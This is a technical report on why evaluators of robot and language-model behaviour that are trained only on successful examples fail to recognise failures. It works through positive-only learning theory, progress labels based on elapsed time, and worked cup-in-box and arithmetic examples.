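# Why evaluators trained only on successful demonstrations miss failures

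## What evaluators are and how success-only training works

An evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another system. A robot evaluator usually takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, and returns a number for how well the robot carried out the instruction. An evaluator for language models takes a question and either an answer or a worked solution. The system being evaluated is called the policy, which may be a robot's controller or the language model that wrote the answer. A rollout is one recorded attempt by a policy at a task.

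Many evaluators learn only from successful examples, and they often give failures high scores. A common explanation is that a model cannot recognise failure if its training data contained none. Whether this is true depends largely on how the evaluator learns and what people use it for.

### Reward models, progress models, verifiers and judges

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, give a definition that covers most robot evaluators: a function R(o₁, …, o_T; c) that maps T observations and an instruction c to a sequence of scores r₁, …, r_T, one for each moment. The different names for evaluators mostly reflect how people use the scores. A reward model supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning, where a policy tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. A progress model estimates how much of the task is complete, typically on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier checks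 whether an answer or a proposed action is right. A step verifier, which papers usually call a process reward model, checks each step of a written solution. A judge is typically a general-purpose language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), prompted to grade an attempt.

The names for evaluators overlap badly. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 robotic methods and sorted them into five families by what they estimate: whether the robot finished the task, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how much time or reward remains, or several of these. Progress is harder to estimate than success. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that one image can stand for different amounts of progress under different instructions, and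 that the right value can depend on what the robot did earlier and whether it has since undone that work.

### What people use them for

The most demanding use of an evaluator is training a policy. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used its evaluator to improve a pretrained robot policy by reinforcement learning, raising success on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. The evaluator's success predictions determined when each attempt ended, and people stepped in only to reset the scene.

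An evaluator can also choose among attempts while the policy stays fixed. The policy proposes several actions or answers, the evaluator scores each, and the system keeps the one with the best score. Evaluators can also filter recorded data. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,000 attempts at each of six simulated tasks, using policies that succeeded about half the time. They discarded the attempts that their evaluator scored poorly and trained new policies on the rest. Other evaluators monitor a robot while it is moving. The detector in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm as soon as a score crosses a threshold that changes over the course of the task.

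An evaluator can be good enough for one of these jobs but not another. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that selection only requires ranking the candidates correctly, whereas a policy trained on the evaluator's score will learn to produce whatever the evaluator overrates.

### A running example

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the box", which takes five steps: the gripper reaches the cup, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the box and releases it inside. A camera records one frame after each event. True progress is the number of steps that have been completed and not undone, divided by five.

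| Rollout | What the frames show | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | reach, grasp, lift, carry, release | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Drop without recovery | reach, grasp, lift, cup falls to the table, empty gripper opens over the box | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| Drop and regrasp | reach, grasp, lift, cup falls to the table, reach, grasp, lift, carry, release | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |

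An arithmetic problem is the language counterpart. Twelve boxes hold fifteen cups each, thirty cups break, and two shops share the rest equally. To find each shop's share, a language model writes 12 × 15 = 180, then 180 − 30 = 140, then 140 ÷ 2 = 70. The subtraction is wrong, and a solution that ends at 70 resembles the drop without recovery. If the model then checks its work, corrects 180 − 30 to 150 and finishes with 75, the solution resembles the drop and regrasp.

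A regression is a loss of progress already made, such as the fall from 0.6 to 0 when the gripper loses the cup. Recovery is behaviour that restores the lost progress, such as the second grasp or the line that corrects the subtraction. The subtraction example fits a little less well because the correct 180 is still on the page, but anything the model builds on 140 is worthless until it corrects the error. Regressions are common in real robot work. Liang and colleagues labelled the task state moment by moment in recordings of learned policies on real robots, and found at least one regression in over half of the executions.

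How a score should change when the policy drops the cup depends on what the score estimates. A progress score should fall to zero, but an estimate of eventual success may barely need to change if this policy nearly always picks the cup up again.

In this report, a false acceptance is a failure scored as a success, such as giving the drop without recovery a high final score or marking 70 as correct. A false alarm is a success flagged as a failure, such as rejecting the regrasp because of the earlier drop or rejecting the answer 75 because a wrong line precedes it. Papers use "false positive" for both. Xu and colleagues code failure as 1, so their false positives are successes that the detector flagged. Ma and colleagues use the term for failures that slip through a filter into the training data, and Tian and colleagues use it for failures that an evaluator over-rewards. A low false positive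 rate can therefore mean few false alarms in one paper and few false acceptances in another.

### Why the data holds so few failures

Laboratories record most robot demonstrations to train policies by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, usually by remote control, and the policy learns to reproduce the movements. Laboratories tend to discard failed attempts so that the policy doesn't learn to copy them.

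The largest shared collection grew this way. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot, and trained imitation policies on some of them. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, wanted to train an evaluator on the same collection, they found it "success-heavy" and short of failures, which suits imitation but not a model that must tell partial progress from failure. However, Ma and colleagues note that two of its datasets, QT-Opt and RoboNet, were collected autonomously and contain many suboptimal attempts.

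Robot datasets usually leave out failed attempts, but DROID, collected at thirteen institutions with the same robot arm, gives a rare count of them. In *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), operators marked whether each attempt succeeded. About 76,000 did, and roughly 16,000, more than one in six, did not. The public release includes the failures, but the dataset's advertised size excludes them, and later users may drop them. The DROID subset that *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes for training a robot policy holds 74,604 episodes, all marked successful. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, reports that people frequently discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

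Another reason is that useful failure data can be hard to obtain. Tian and colleagues point out that robot data accumulates only as fast as the robot moves, and that a dangerous failure can damage equipment, so few laboratories collect failures deliberately. This is less of a problem for language models, because bad text is abundant and easy to generate. But training a step verifier requires knowing which line of a solution went wrong, and a wrong final answer alone doesn't show that.

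Successful demonstrations are also easier to label. Their progress can be marked as a straight line from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. *ROBOMETER* (Liang et al.) points out that this shortcut doesn't work for failed attempts, in which progress may rise and fall several times. Someone has to watch the video and mark where those changes happen.

The shortage has begun to ease as recent datasets add failures to a stock of data that people gathered for a different purpose. Liang and colleagues assembled over a million trajectories for *ROBOMETER* and deliberately kept a substantial number of failed and suboptimal ones. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contributes 124,354 trajectories that cover diverse failures in 85 manipulation tasks, and it annotates when the failure occurs in 29,500 of them.

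### How an evaluator learns from successes

Success-only data consists of training examples that all end in success. The usual method turns each recording into a series of small prediction problems, one per frame. In the clean success, which has T = 5 frames, frame t receives the label t/T, so the labels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Ma and colleagues define progress in an expert recording this way, as a steady rise from 0 at the start to 1 once the goal holds.

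The model then takes the frames and the instruction and predicts a score r_t for each frame, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the sum of (r_t − t/T)² over the recording. Tian and colleagues write out the objective of one such model, ReWiND. Its first term is this sum, and its second term pushes the scores of artificially spoiled videos towards zero. The first term alone is the simplest form of success-only training. Variants mostly keep the same idea but change the calculation. *ROBOMETER*, for example, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. It also learns a separate success label, which is 0 on every frame of a demonstration except the last.

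Success-only data can include recordings with mistakes. The drop and regrasp counts because it ends in success, and its label keeps rising even during the drop.

Other methods don't use progress labels. Xu and colleagues' detector learns what successful rollouts look like and treats a large enough departure from them as a warning. Ma and colleagues don't train a model. They show an existing vision-language model the frames of a video in shuffled order and ask what percentage of the task is complete in each one, sometimes after giving it one or two successful examples.

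"Success-only" describes the task data, not everything the evaluator has learned. Many recent evaluators start from a vision-language model already trained on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, and some of that material presumably shows dropped cups. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that any distinction the evaluator can't learn from the task labels has to come from that earlier training or from other data. How much carries over from the earlier training is an empirical question.

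### Three measures

Value-order correlation measures how closely predicted progress follows the time order of the frames in a recording, on a scale from −1 to 1. If an evaluator scores the five frames of the clean success 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, their ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, against a time order of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Two frames are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2, and Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.90. Ma and colleagues introduced the measure as a rank correlation, but both the *ROBOMETER* paper and the survey use Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves and gives 0.94 here. Small differences between papers therefore mean little.

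If one already trusts the evaluator, the measure can also be used to test the recordings. Ma and colleagues used it to grade parts of Open X-Embodiment and obtained an average of 0.74 for RT-1, a set of human demonstrations, and −0.85 for RoboNet. DROID scored −0.01 even though its demonstrations were successful. They found many low-scoring DROID recordings in which the camera angle missed the robot's motion, or the arm or the objects it handled were largely hidden.

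Value-order correlation has an obvious gap as a test of evaluators, because a method can pass it by tracking only elapsed time. Liang and colleagues included in their benchmark a control that ignores the video and outputs elapsed time as a fraction of the total. It scored 1.000, higher than every evaluator they tested.

Kendall's tau compares whole rollouts instead of frames. The version used here, tau-a, takes the final score of each rollout and computes (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs. For example, suppose an evaluator scores three attempts at the cup task, giving 0.7 to the drop without recovery, 0.6 to a partial success in which the robot stops with the cup still in its grip above the box, and 0.9 to the clean success. It wrongly ranks the failure above the partial success but orders the other two pairs correctly, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The clock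 scores 0 because it gives every finished recording a 1, and tied pairs count as neither right nor wrong.

The last measure is the average final score of successes minus the average final score of failures on the same task. If the clean success gets 0.9, the drop and regrasp 0.8 and the drop without recovery 0.7, the gap is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Unlike tau, it reflects how far apart the scores are, which matters when setting a threshold. It also depends on the evaluator's scale, so a model whose scores all fall between 0.4 and 0.5 can rank rollouts perfectly and still show a tiny gap.

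The three measures can disagree sharply on real data. Liang and colleagues tested evaluators on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections. A general vision-language model fully fine-tuned on it reached a value-order correlation of 0.727, but its Kendall's tau was 0.102 and its gap 0.008. *ROBOMETER*, which was not fine-tuned on the dataset, had a lower correlation (0.652) but a much higher tau (0.436) and gap (0.141).

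## What can be learned from correct examples alone

An evaluator that accepts every rollout makes no errors on 1,000 successful demonstrations. On rollouts from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, it wrongly accepts the 80% that fail. The demonstrations provide no evidence against this evaluator, because a perfect one would also accept them all, but a single labelled failure would be enough to rule it out.

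So at least one terrible evaluator is always consistent with success-only data, but a training method won't necessarily choose it. The method could instead choose an evaluator that accepts as little as the data allow. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied when this kind of cautious strategy succeeds. The answer depends on what the method can assume about the boundary between success and failure.

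### Positive-only learning

The theory treats an evaluator as a yes-or-no classifier. Setting a threshold turns any scoring evaluator into one. Let D be the distribution of rollouts that the policy produces, and let h* be the set of rollouts that really succeed. The learner (the training method) is given neither, but it is given a class H of candidate sets, called hypotheses, that is guaranteed to include h*.

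In ordinary supervised learning, the learner receives labeled rollouts drawn from D. In positive-only learning, it receives n independent draws from D₊, which is D restricted to h*, so it sees only successes. Its output ĥ must still do well on everything the policy produces, so the error Pr[ĥ(x) ≠ h*(x)], for x drawn from the full distribution D, must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, call a class learnable if some sample size n(ε, δ) suffices for every target in the class and every distribution D that gives the target a nonzero probability. This is a variant of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theoretical model of learning from examples.

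The cautious strategy is the closure rule. The learner keeps every hypothesis in H that contains all the successes it has seen, and accepts a new rollout only if all of those hypotheses accept it. The set of rollouts it accepts is called the closure of the sample. The correct hypothesis h* is always among those kept, so the closure lies inside h* and the rule never accepts a failure. Its only errors are false alarms, where it rejects a correct rollout, so its performance depends on how quickly these become rarer as it sees more successes.

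A class of hypotheses can be learned from labelled successes and failures exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is finite. A class shatters a set of k points if, for each of the set's 2ᵏ subsets, some hypothesis in the class contains the points in that subset and none of the others. The VC dimension is the largest k for which the class shatters some set of k points, or infinite if there is no largest k.

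Learning from successes alone requires a stronger condition. Let H∩ be the class of all finite intersections of hypotheses in H. Then H is learnable from successes alone if and only if H∩ has finite VC dimension, in which case the closure rule works. Ben-David and colleagues trace this theorem to a 1989 thesis by Gereb-Graus. It applies to improper learning, where the output may lie outside H, as an intersection of hypotheses often does.

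### Rectangles and half-planes

Suppose that success in the cup task depends only on the cup's final position, given by two coordinates, and that the successful positions fill an axis-aligned rectangle. The designer knows this but not where the rectangle is. Axis-aligned rectangles have VC dimension 4. They can shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they can't shatter any five points, because a rectangle containing the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest contains all five. The intersection of two overlapping axis-aligned rectangles is another one, so taking intersections doesn't raise the VC dimension, and the class is learnable from successes alone.

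Here the closure is the tightest box around the observed positions. Its error can be bounded using four strips, one along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to hold ε/4 of the successes. If the sample has a point in every strip, the box misses at most ε of the successes. The chance that n successes all avoid one particular strip is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one strip stays empty is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is below 4e^(−nε/4). Setting this last bound equal to δ gives n = (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 351 successes. With 1,000 successes, the box accepts no failures and, with 95% confidence, rejects at most 1.8% of future successes. The same number of demonstrations could not rule out the evaluator that accepts everything, but the guarantee for the box does not depend on ruling it out.

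Now suppose the robot succeeds if it pushes the cup past a straight line whose position and angle are unknown. The hypotheses are half-planes, which have VC dimension 3. By that measure they are simpler than rectangles, and they are easy to learn from labelled examples. But their intersections include all convex polygons, which can shatter any number of points on a circle, because a polygon with any chosen subset of the points as its corners excludes the rest. The VC dimension of H∩ is therefore infinite, so half-planes are not learnable from successes alone.

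In one bad case, a million points lie on a circle and the line cuts off exactly one of them, which is the only failure. The policy lands on that point half the time and on a random other point the rest of the time. After 1,000 successes, the learner has seen at most 1,000 points. The failure is one of the 999,000 or more unseen points, and the sample gives no information about which one. A learner that accepts all the unseen points also accepts the failure, so it errs on half of all rollouts. The closure rule rejects all the unseen points, including nearly every future success, so it also errs on almost half. Accepting only some of the unseen points reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the expected error stays near one half. If the learner had labeled rollouts instead, it would see the failure within the first few.

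*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) proves that if H∩ has infinite VC dimension, then for any learner and any sample size there is a target and a distribution on which the error stays above a fixed constant at least half of the time. This holds even when half of all rollouts are successes, so the result doesn't depend on success being rare. It applies to any class that contains the half-planes, because intersections of half-planes already have infinite VC dimension. One such class is a neural network whose last layer can draw any straight boundary through two freely varying features, and most learned evaluators are at least that flexible. For them, no guarantee from success-only data can cover every possible target and every possible policy.

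The circle is hard because the class contains hypotheses that accept everything except one point. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, found that this pattern can make a class unlearnable even when the learner can ask questions. In the model they study, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, the learner sees successes, must avoid false acceptances entirely, and may also ask whether any point of its choosing is a success. Half-planes become learnable under these rules, and the number of questions grows very slowly as the required accuracy rises. But on an infinite domain, the class made up of "accept everything" and every "accept all but one point" stays unlearnable, even though its VC dimension is only 1, because no finite number of questions is sure to hit the one bad point. A question answered "no" gives the learner a labelled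 failure, so the half-plane result is good evidence that a few well-chosen failures help a great deal, but little evidence for training without them.

### When the output must come from the class

The closure rule outputs an intersection of hypotheses, but a training run normally returns one network from the family it searched, which theorists call proper learning. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class is properly learnable from successes exactly when its VC dimension is finite and it satisfies a condition they call uniform exterior separability. This condition requires that for every tolerance η there is a list length M such that, for any sample of successes, some M hypotheses all fit the sample and no point outside its closure belongs to more than a fraction η of them. A learner that picks one of these M hypotheses at random therefore accepts any particular failure with probability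 at most η.

With labelled data and finite VC dimension, any hypothesis that fits the examples is good enough once there are enough of them. Ben-David and colleagues show that this fails when the examples are all successes, because some classes are properly learnable but not by any deterministic rule that always outputs a fitting hypothesis. Such rules are closer to ordinary evaluator training than the closure rule is, so a perfect fit to the demonstrations can be worthless even where a better method exists. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a learner needs randomness. This happens only on enormous uncountable domains, so it has no bearing on robots.

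### Worked solutions

The same reasoning applies to step verifiers. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that has a finite class of |H| candidate verifiers and receives random problems, each with one randomly chosen correct solution. If the learner accepts a solution only when every verifier that fits the examples accepts it, it never accepts a faulty one. But in the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to |H|, whereas with labelled errors it grows with the logarithm of |H|. For a million candidates, that means 1,000,000 examples compared with about 14, before factors for accuracy and confidence. As with the circle, their worst case divides the possible solutions into |H| groups, and each verifier rejects exactly one group.

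A class of verifiers with more structure can be learned from far fewer examples. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference and each verifier allows some subset of them. That makes 2²⁰ verifiers, or just over a million, but the learner only has to collect the rules that appear in correct solutions, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules rather than the number of verifiers.

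Balcan and colleagues also describe a way to generate failures from successes. If each training problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, then any departure from them must be an error. The learner can then generate as many labelled errors as it likes, which restores logarithmic growth. In the arithmetic example, changing 180 − 30 = 150 to 180 − 30 = 140 would give a faulty step. However, the list of solutions has to be complete. A student could also halve both numbers first, writing 180 ÷ 2 = 90, then 30 ÷ 2 = 15, then 90 − 15 = 75. If the list omits this solution, the learner will treat its steps as errors. Balcan and colleagues accept this limitation, since their verifier counts as correct only what its reference solutions contain.

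### Unlimited examples

All these results require a sample size fixed in advance. A learner with an endless supply of successes might eventually learn what counts as a success. E. Mark Gold studied this setting in 1967. An adversary picks a target set K from a countable collection that the learner knows, then lists the members of K one at a time, in any order, possibly with repeats, leaving none out. After each member, the learner guesses which set K is. The learner identifies the collection in the limit if, for every target and every listing, its guesses eventually settle on K for good.

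Gold showed that even this can be impossible. Take the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all natural numbers. The adversary lists 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} might be the target. The adversary then lists 2 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then does the same with 3, and so on forever. The complete list contains every natural number, so the target is the infinite set, but the learner guesses a finite set infinitely often and never settles. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses much the same tactic to defeat learners that may name two candidates at every step.

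In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of sets can be learned from correct examples alone. Every set L in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no set in the collection lying strictly inside L contains in full. The single number n is a tell-tale for {1, …, n}. The set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite group of numbers has a largest member m, and {1, …, m} contains the whole group.

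Labelled failures remove the obstacle. If the adversary must list every point in the domain and mark it as in or out, a learner can identify every countable collection, as Gold also proved. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates both theorems and shows how fragile learning from successes can be when the data contains mistakes. Suppose every hypothesis accepts all points but one. With clean successes, the learner can find the exception because it is the only point that never appears. If even one failure may slip into the list, a list of all points is compatible with every hypothesis, so the learner can't tell them apart. The learner does better with pairs of examples known only to have different labels. Every correct pair contains the exceptional point, so the learner can find it despite any finite number of bad pairs.

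### Detecting hallucinations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's model to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. K is now the set of correct statements, and G is the set of statements the language model can produce. The detector receives the members of K one by one and can check whether any statement belongs to G. After each step it guesses whether G contains anything outside K, and it succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on. The paper proves that a collection has a successful detector if and only if it is identifiable in the limit.

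One direction is straightforward, because a method that identifies K can be turned into a detector. The detector runs the method and treats its current guess as the truth. At step t, it checks the first t statements in the domain and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess has settled on K and t has passed the first false statement in G, if there is one, every report is correct.

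For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. At step t, the learner takes the first t sets in the collection and discards any that lack an example seen so far. It then runs the detector on each remaining set, as though that set were the output of a language model, and guesses the first one the detector clears. A set that lacks some member of K is discarded once that member appears. A set that contains K and more always passes that check, but the detector eventually flags it as hallucinating. K survives both checks, so the guesses settle on it.

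Detection is therefore impossible for Gold's sets. If the language model can produce every natural number, the adversary can repeat each number until the detector reports a hallucination before moving to the next. This forces infinitely many false alarms about a model that makes no errors. Detection is possible for a different collection, the multiples of i for each i, because any set in the collection that contains i contains all of its multiples, which makes i a tell-tale for that set of multiples. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly use this collection as an example where detection is impossible.

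With labelled errors, a simple detector works for every countable collection. It reports a hallucination as soon as it finds that G contains a statement labelled false, and not before. If G contains a false statement, that statement eventually appears in the list.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, and it does support it, but rather loosely. Their labelled list eventually includes every false statement, which no group of experts could supply, and they leave open how many labelled errors would be enough. Their detector also has to judge the language model as a whole, so one false statement counts as much as a million. Catching only common failures is easier, and they name a version of that problem as future work.

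Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite sets, a learner that sees only members of one set K in the collection can eventually generate new members of K without error, even if it never identifies K. In this model at least, correct examples are enough to learn to act correctly but often not enough to learn to recognise mistakes.

### What the theorems leave open

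The impossibility results are about worst cases, and the circle example uses a contrived distribution in which half of all rollouts land on a single point. The smoothed analysis by Lee and colleagues rules out such extremes. It assumes that the learner has unlabelled samples from a reference distribution R, and that D(S) ≤ R(S)^(1/q)/σ for every set of rollouts S, with known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q ≥ 1. This means the policy cannot concentrate on rollouts that are very rare in the reference data. If half of the reference data comes from the policy and the rest from anywhere, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. In the circle example with a uniform reference, σ could be at most 0.000002.

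Under this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. For q = 1, the number of samples needed grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by (εσ)². The basic step looks for a hypothesis that contains nearly all the successes and as few of the reference samples as possible. An evaluator that accepts everything contains every reference sample, so it scores badly on this criterion. The full algorithm repeats the step about 1/ε times, each time concentrating on the region where the previous hypothesis is unreliable, and accepts only what all the hypotheses accept.

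This is much more hopeful, but it requires reference data that covers the cases where the policy fails as well as successes, although nobody has to label the failures. Unlabelled rollouts from the policy itself are even better. François Denis showed in 1998 that adding them to the successes makes every PAC-learnable class learnable.

Robot evaluators also break the theory's assumption that the examples are successes of the policy being scored, because demonstrations usually come from a person steering the robot. The tightest box still makes no false acceptances, provided that the examples are real successes and the true region is a rectangle. But the limit on false alarms no longer holds. A policy may place the cup in a corner of the true region that the demonstrations don't cover, and the evaluator will reject it. Detectors that flag departures from successful behaviour have the same problem.

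Finally, the theorems require one method to work for every target in the class, so they don't account for the benefit of guessing well which targets are likely. Evaluators built on pretrained vision-language models start with many such guesses, so fine-tuning them on successes isn't really learning from positive examples alone. The demonstrations still can't rule out an evaluator that accepts everything. Whether training moves the model towards accepting everything depends partly on which outputs the labels reward.

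## Progress labels taken from elapsed time

Training on the usual progress label, the elapsed fraction t/T, rewards an evaluator for scores that rise with time. Zhang and colleagues found that time order is the most common source of automatic progress labels, and new systems still use it. For example, *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) trains on the same fraction, shifted to run from −1 to 0.

### What the squared loss teaches

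Let X be whatever the evaluator sees when it scores a frame, which may be one image and an instruction or a longer stretch of video. Training looks for the function f that minimises the average of (f(X) − t/T)² over all frames of all recordings. For a particular input x and a candidate score a, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(a − t/T)² | X = x] = (a − E[t/T | X = x])² + Var(t/T | X = x)

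The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best score is f*(x) = E[t/T | X = x], the average fraction of the recording that had elapsed when x appeared. This score matches progress only to the extent that progress follows elapsed time.

Suppose a successful recording of the cup task has ten frames. The robot drops the cup at frame 5, regrasps it at frame 8, and carries it to the box between frames 9 and 10.

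| Frame | Scene | True progress | Label t/T | Best single-frame score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup on table, gripper away | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | gripper at cup | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | cup grasped | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | cup lifted | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | cup back on table, gripper still raised | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | cup on table, gripper away | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 7 | gripper at cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
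| 8 | cup grasped | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 9 | cup lifted | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 10 | cup in box | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The label rises by 0.1 as the robot loses the cup. But frames 1 and 6 look the same, so a model that sees one frame at a time has to give them the same score. The best score is the average of their labels, (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35. The model's scores therefore fall from 0.65 to 0.35 after the drop, although none of its labels fell. Clean recordings lower the post-drop score further. If nine of them each show the same table scene once, with the label 0.1, the average over all eleven appearances is about 0.15.

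A model that sees every frame so far can tell the two scenes apart, because only one follows a drop. To fit the labels best, it then scores frame 6 at 0.6, exactly the bad label. More context therefore improves the fit to the labels but makes the evaluation worse.

Some tasks require an evaluator with memory. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick up and place several objects. The first and second pickups look nearly identical, so a model without memory gives them similar scores even though the robot has done more of the task by the second. Because an evaluator for such tasks needs memory, it also needs labels that correctly show lost progress.

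The loss does not constrain the network's scores for inputs that never occur in training. If every recording ends in success, the training data contains no images of an empty gripper opening over the box. The score for such an image depends on how the network generalises, and the image looks much like the last frame of a success.

### No action counts as harmful

Many training methods use changes in progress rather than progress itself. One example is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than what the policy would typically do. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an advantage computed from time-based labels is positive and identical for every frame of a recording. Over a horizon of H frames, the label changes by (t + H)/T − t/T = H/T, so lifting the cup and dropping it receive the same advantage.

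The advantage differs between recordings only because of their length. With H = 10, every action gets 0.10 in a 100-frame recording and 0.05 in a 200-frame one, so a fumble in the shorter recording gets a higher advantage than the most careful movement in the longer one.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it uses progress for reward shaping, which adds γp₍t+1₎ − p₍t₎ to the task reward, where p is predicted progress and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. For the step from frame 4 to frame 5, with γ = 0.99, true progress gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The time labels give 0.495 − 0.4 = +0.095, so an evaluator that has learned them rewards the policy for dropping the cup. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main danger of such labels during exploration, when progress often stalls or reverses.

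Time labels are noisy even when nothing goes wrong. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that in T-shirt folding, a fully flattened shirt could have a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how the recording's time was divided between flattening and folding. A model trained with squared loss learns to predict the average of these labels if it can't tell the recordings apart. Zhao and colleagues warn that if it can, it may learn to predict the differences from fabric texture or the robot's speed.

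Predicting the time between two frames doesn't remove the problem. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains on signed, normalised time differences and presents pairs of frames in either order. Backward pairs have negative targets, which gives the model some examples of decline. But frames 4 and 5 of the cup recording, in their true order, still have a positive target.

### Clock shortcuts

A model can sometimes fit time labels without using the images. If it receives the whole recording with a position marker on each frame, the position divided by the number of frames is exactly t/T. If it receives only the frames so far, counting them gives t, and the typical length of a demonstration gives a reasonable guess at T.

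*RynnValue* (2026) deals with three such shortcuts. Evenly spaced frames have evenly spaced labels, so the method samples frames at irregular intervals. Position in the sequence also predicts the label, so it shuffles the frames and computes targets between neighbours in the shuffled order, which can be positive or negative. A model can also extrapolate from its own earlier scores, which gives a smooth curve that does not reflect failures, so the method restricts the network's attention to keep each prediction from drawing on previous ones. As a simpler precaution against the position shortcut, Chen and colleagues put a position marker on only the first frame, a design they took from ReWiND.

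These changes make the model use the images, but they don't change the labels. The best score for a frame is still an average of elapsed fractions, whether or not the model has a clock.

Models can also score progress by elapsed time without being trained on time labels. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, the frames of a video in their original order, it tended to return steadily rising scores whatever the quality of the attempt, so the value-order correlations of successes and failures had much the same distribution. Shuffling every frame except the first separated the two distributions. Accepting recordings with a correlation above 0.5 then classified 71% of simulated attempts correctly, or 75% when the model also saw one worked example. Since about half of the attempts were successes, this accuracy is useful but far from reliable.

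An evaluator that tracks only elapsed time gets a perfect value-order correlation because its scores always rise with time. On the ten-frame recording, an evaluator that reported the true progress would get only 0.55 (tied frames share their average rank).

Ma and colleagues designed the measure for expert videos, where progress should rise throughout, and researchers still use it. *TOPReward* (2026) first rescales the scores within each recording so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest nearly 1. Rescaling preserves the order of the scores, but it also raises the best moment of a failed attempt to nearly 1, so the rescaled curve can't show whether the robot finished. The method uses the unscaled scores for rewards.

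*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that a score based only on elapsed time always fails. For each failure that a person has marked, the test takes the lowest score in the next three seconds and checks that it is below both the last score before the failure and the score after recovery. "Down–Up" is the percentage of failures that pass. Random scores often pass too. If the three-second window contains k scores, the chance that the lowest of the k + 2 scores falls inside it is k/(k + 2), or 60% for k = 3. *Grana* therefore also measures how often a well-executed moment scores higher than a badly executed one from the same part of the task, which random scores get right half the time.

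### Labels by stage

Chen and colleagues remove much of the timing noise by dividing a task into stages. Annotators mark where each stage begins and ends, and the method calculates the average share of a recording that each stage takes. If stage k has average share α_k and the earlier stages add up to P_(k−1), a frame that is a fraction τ of the way through stage k gets the label

y = P_(k−1) + α_k τ

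In one T-shirt dataset, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time on average, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A flattened shirt therefore always gets a progress label of 0.35, however long the flattening took, and a shirt halfway through folding gets 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625.

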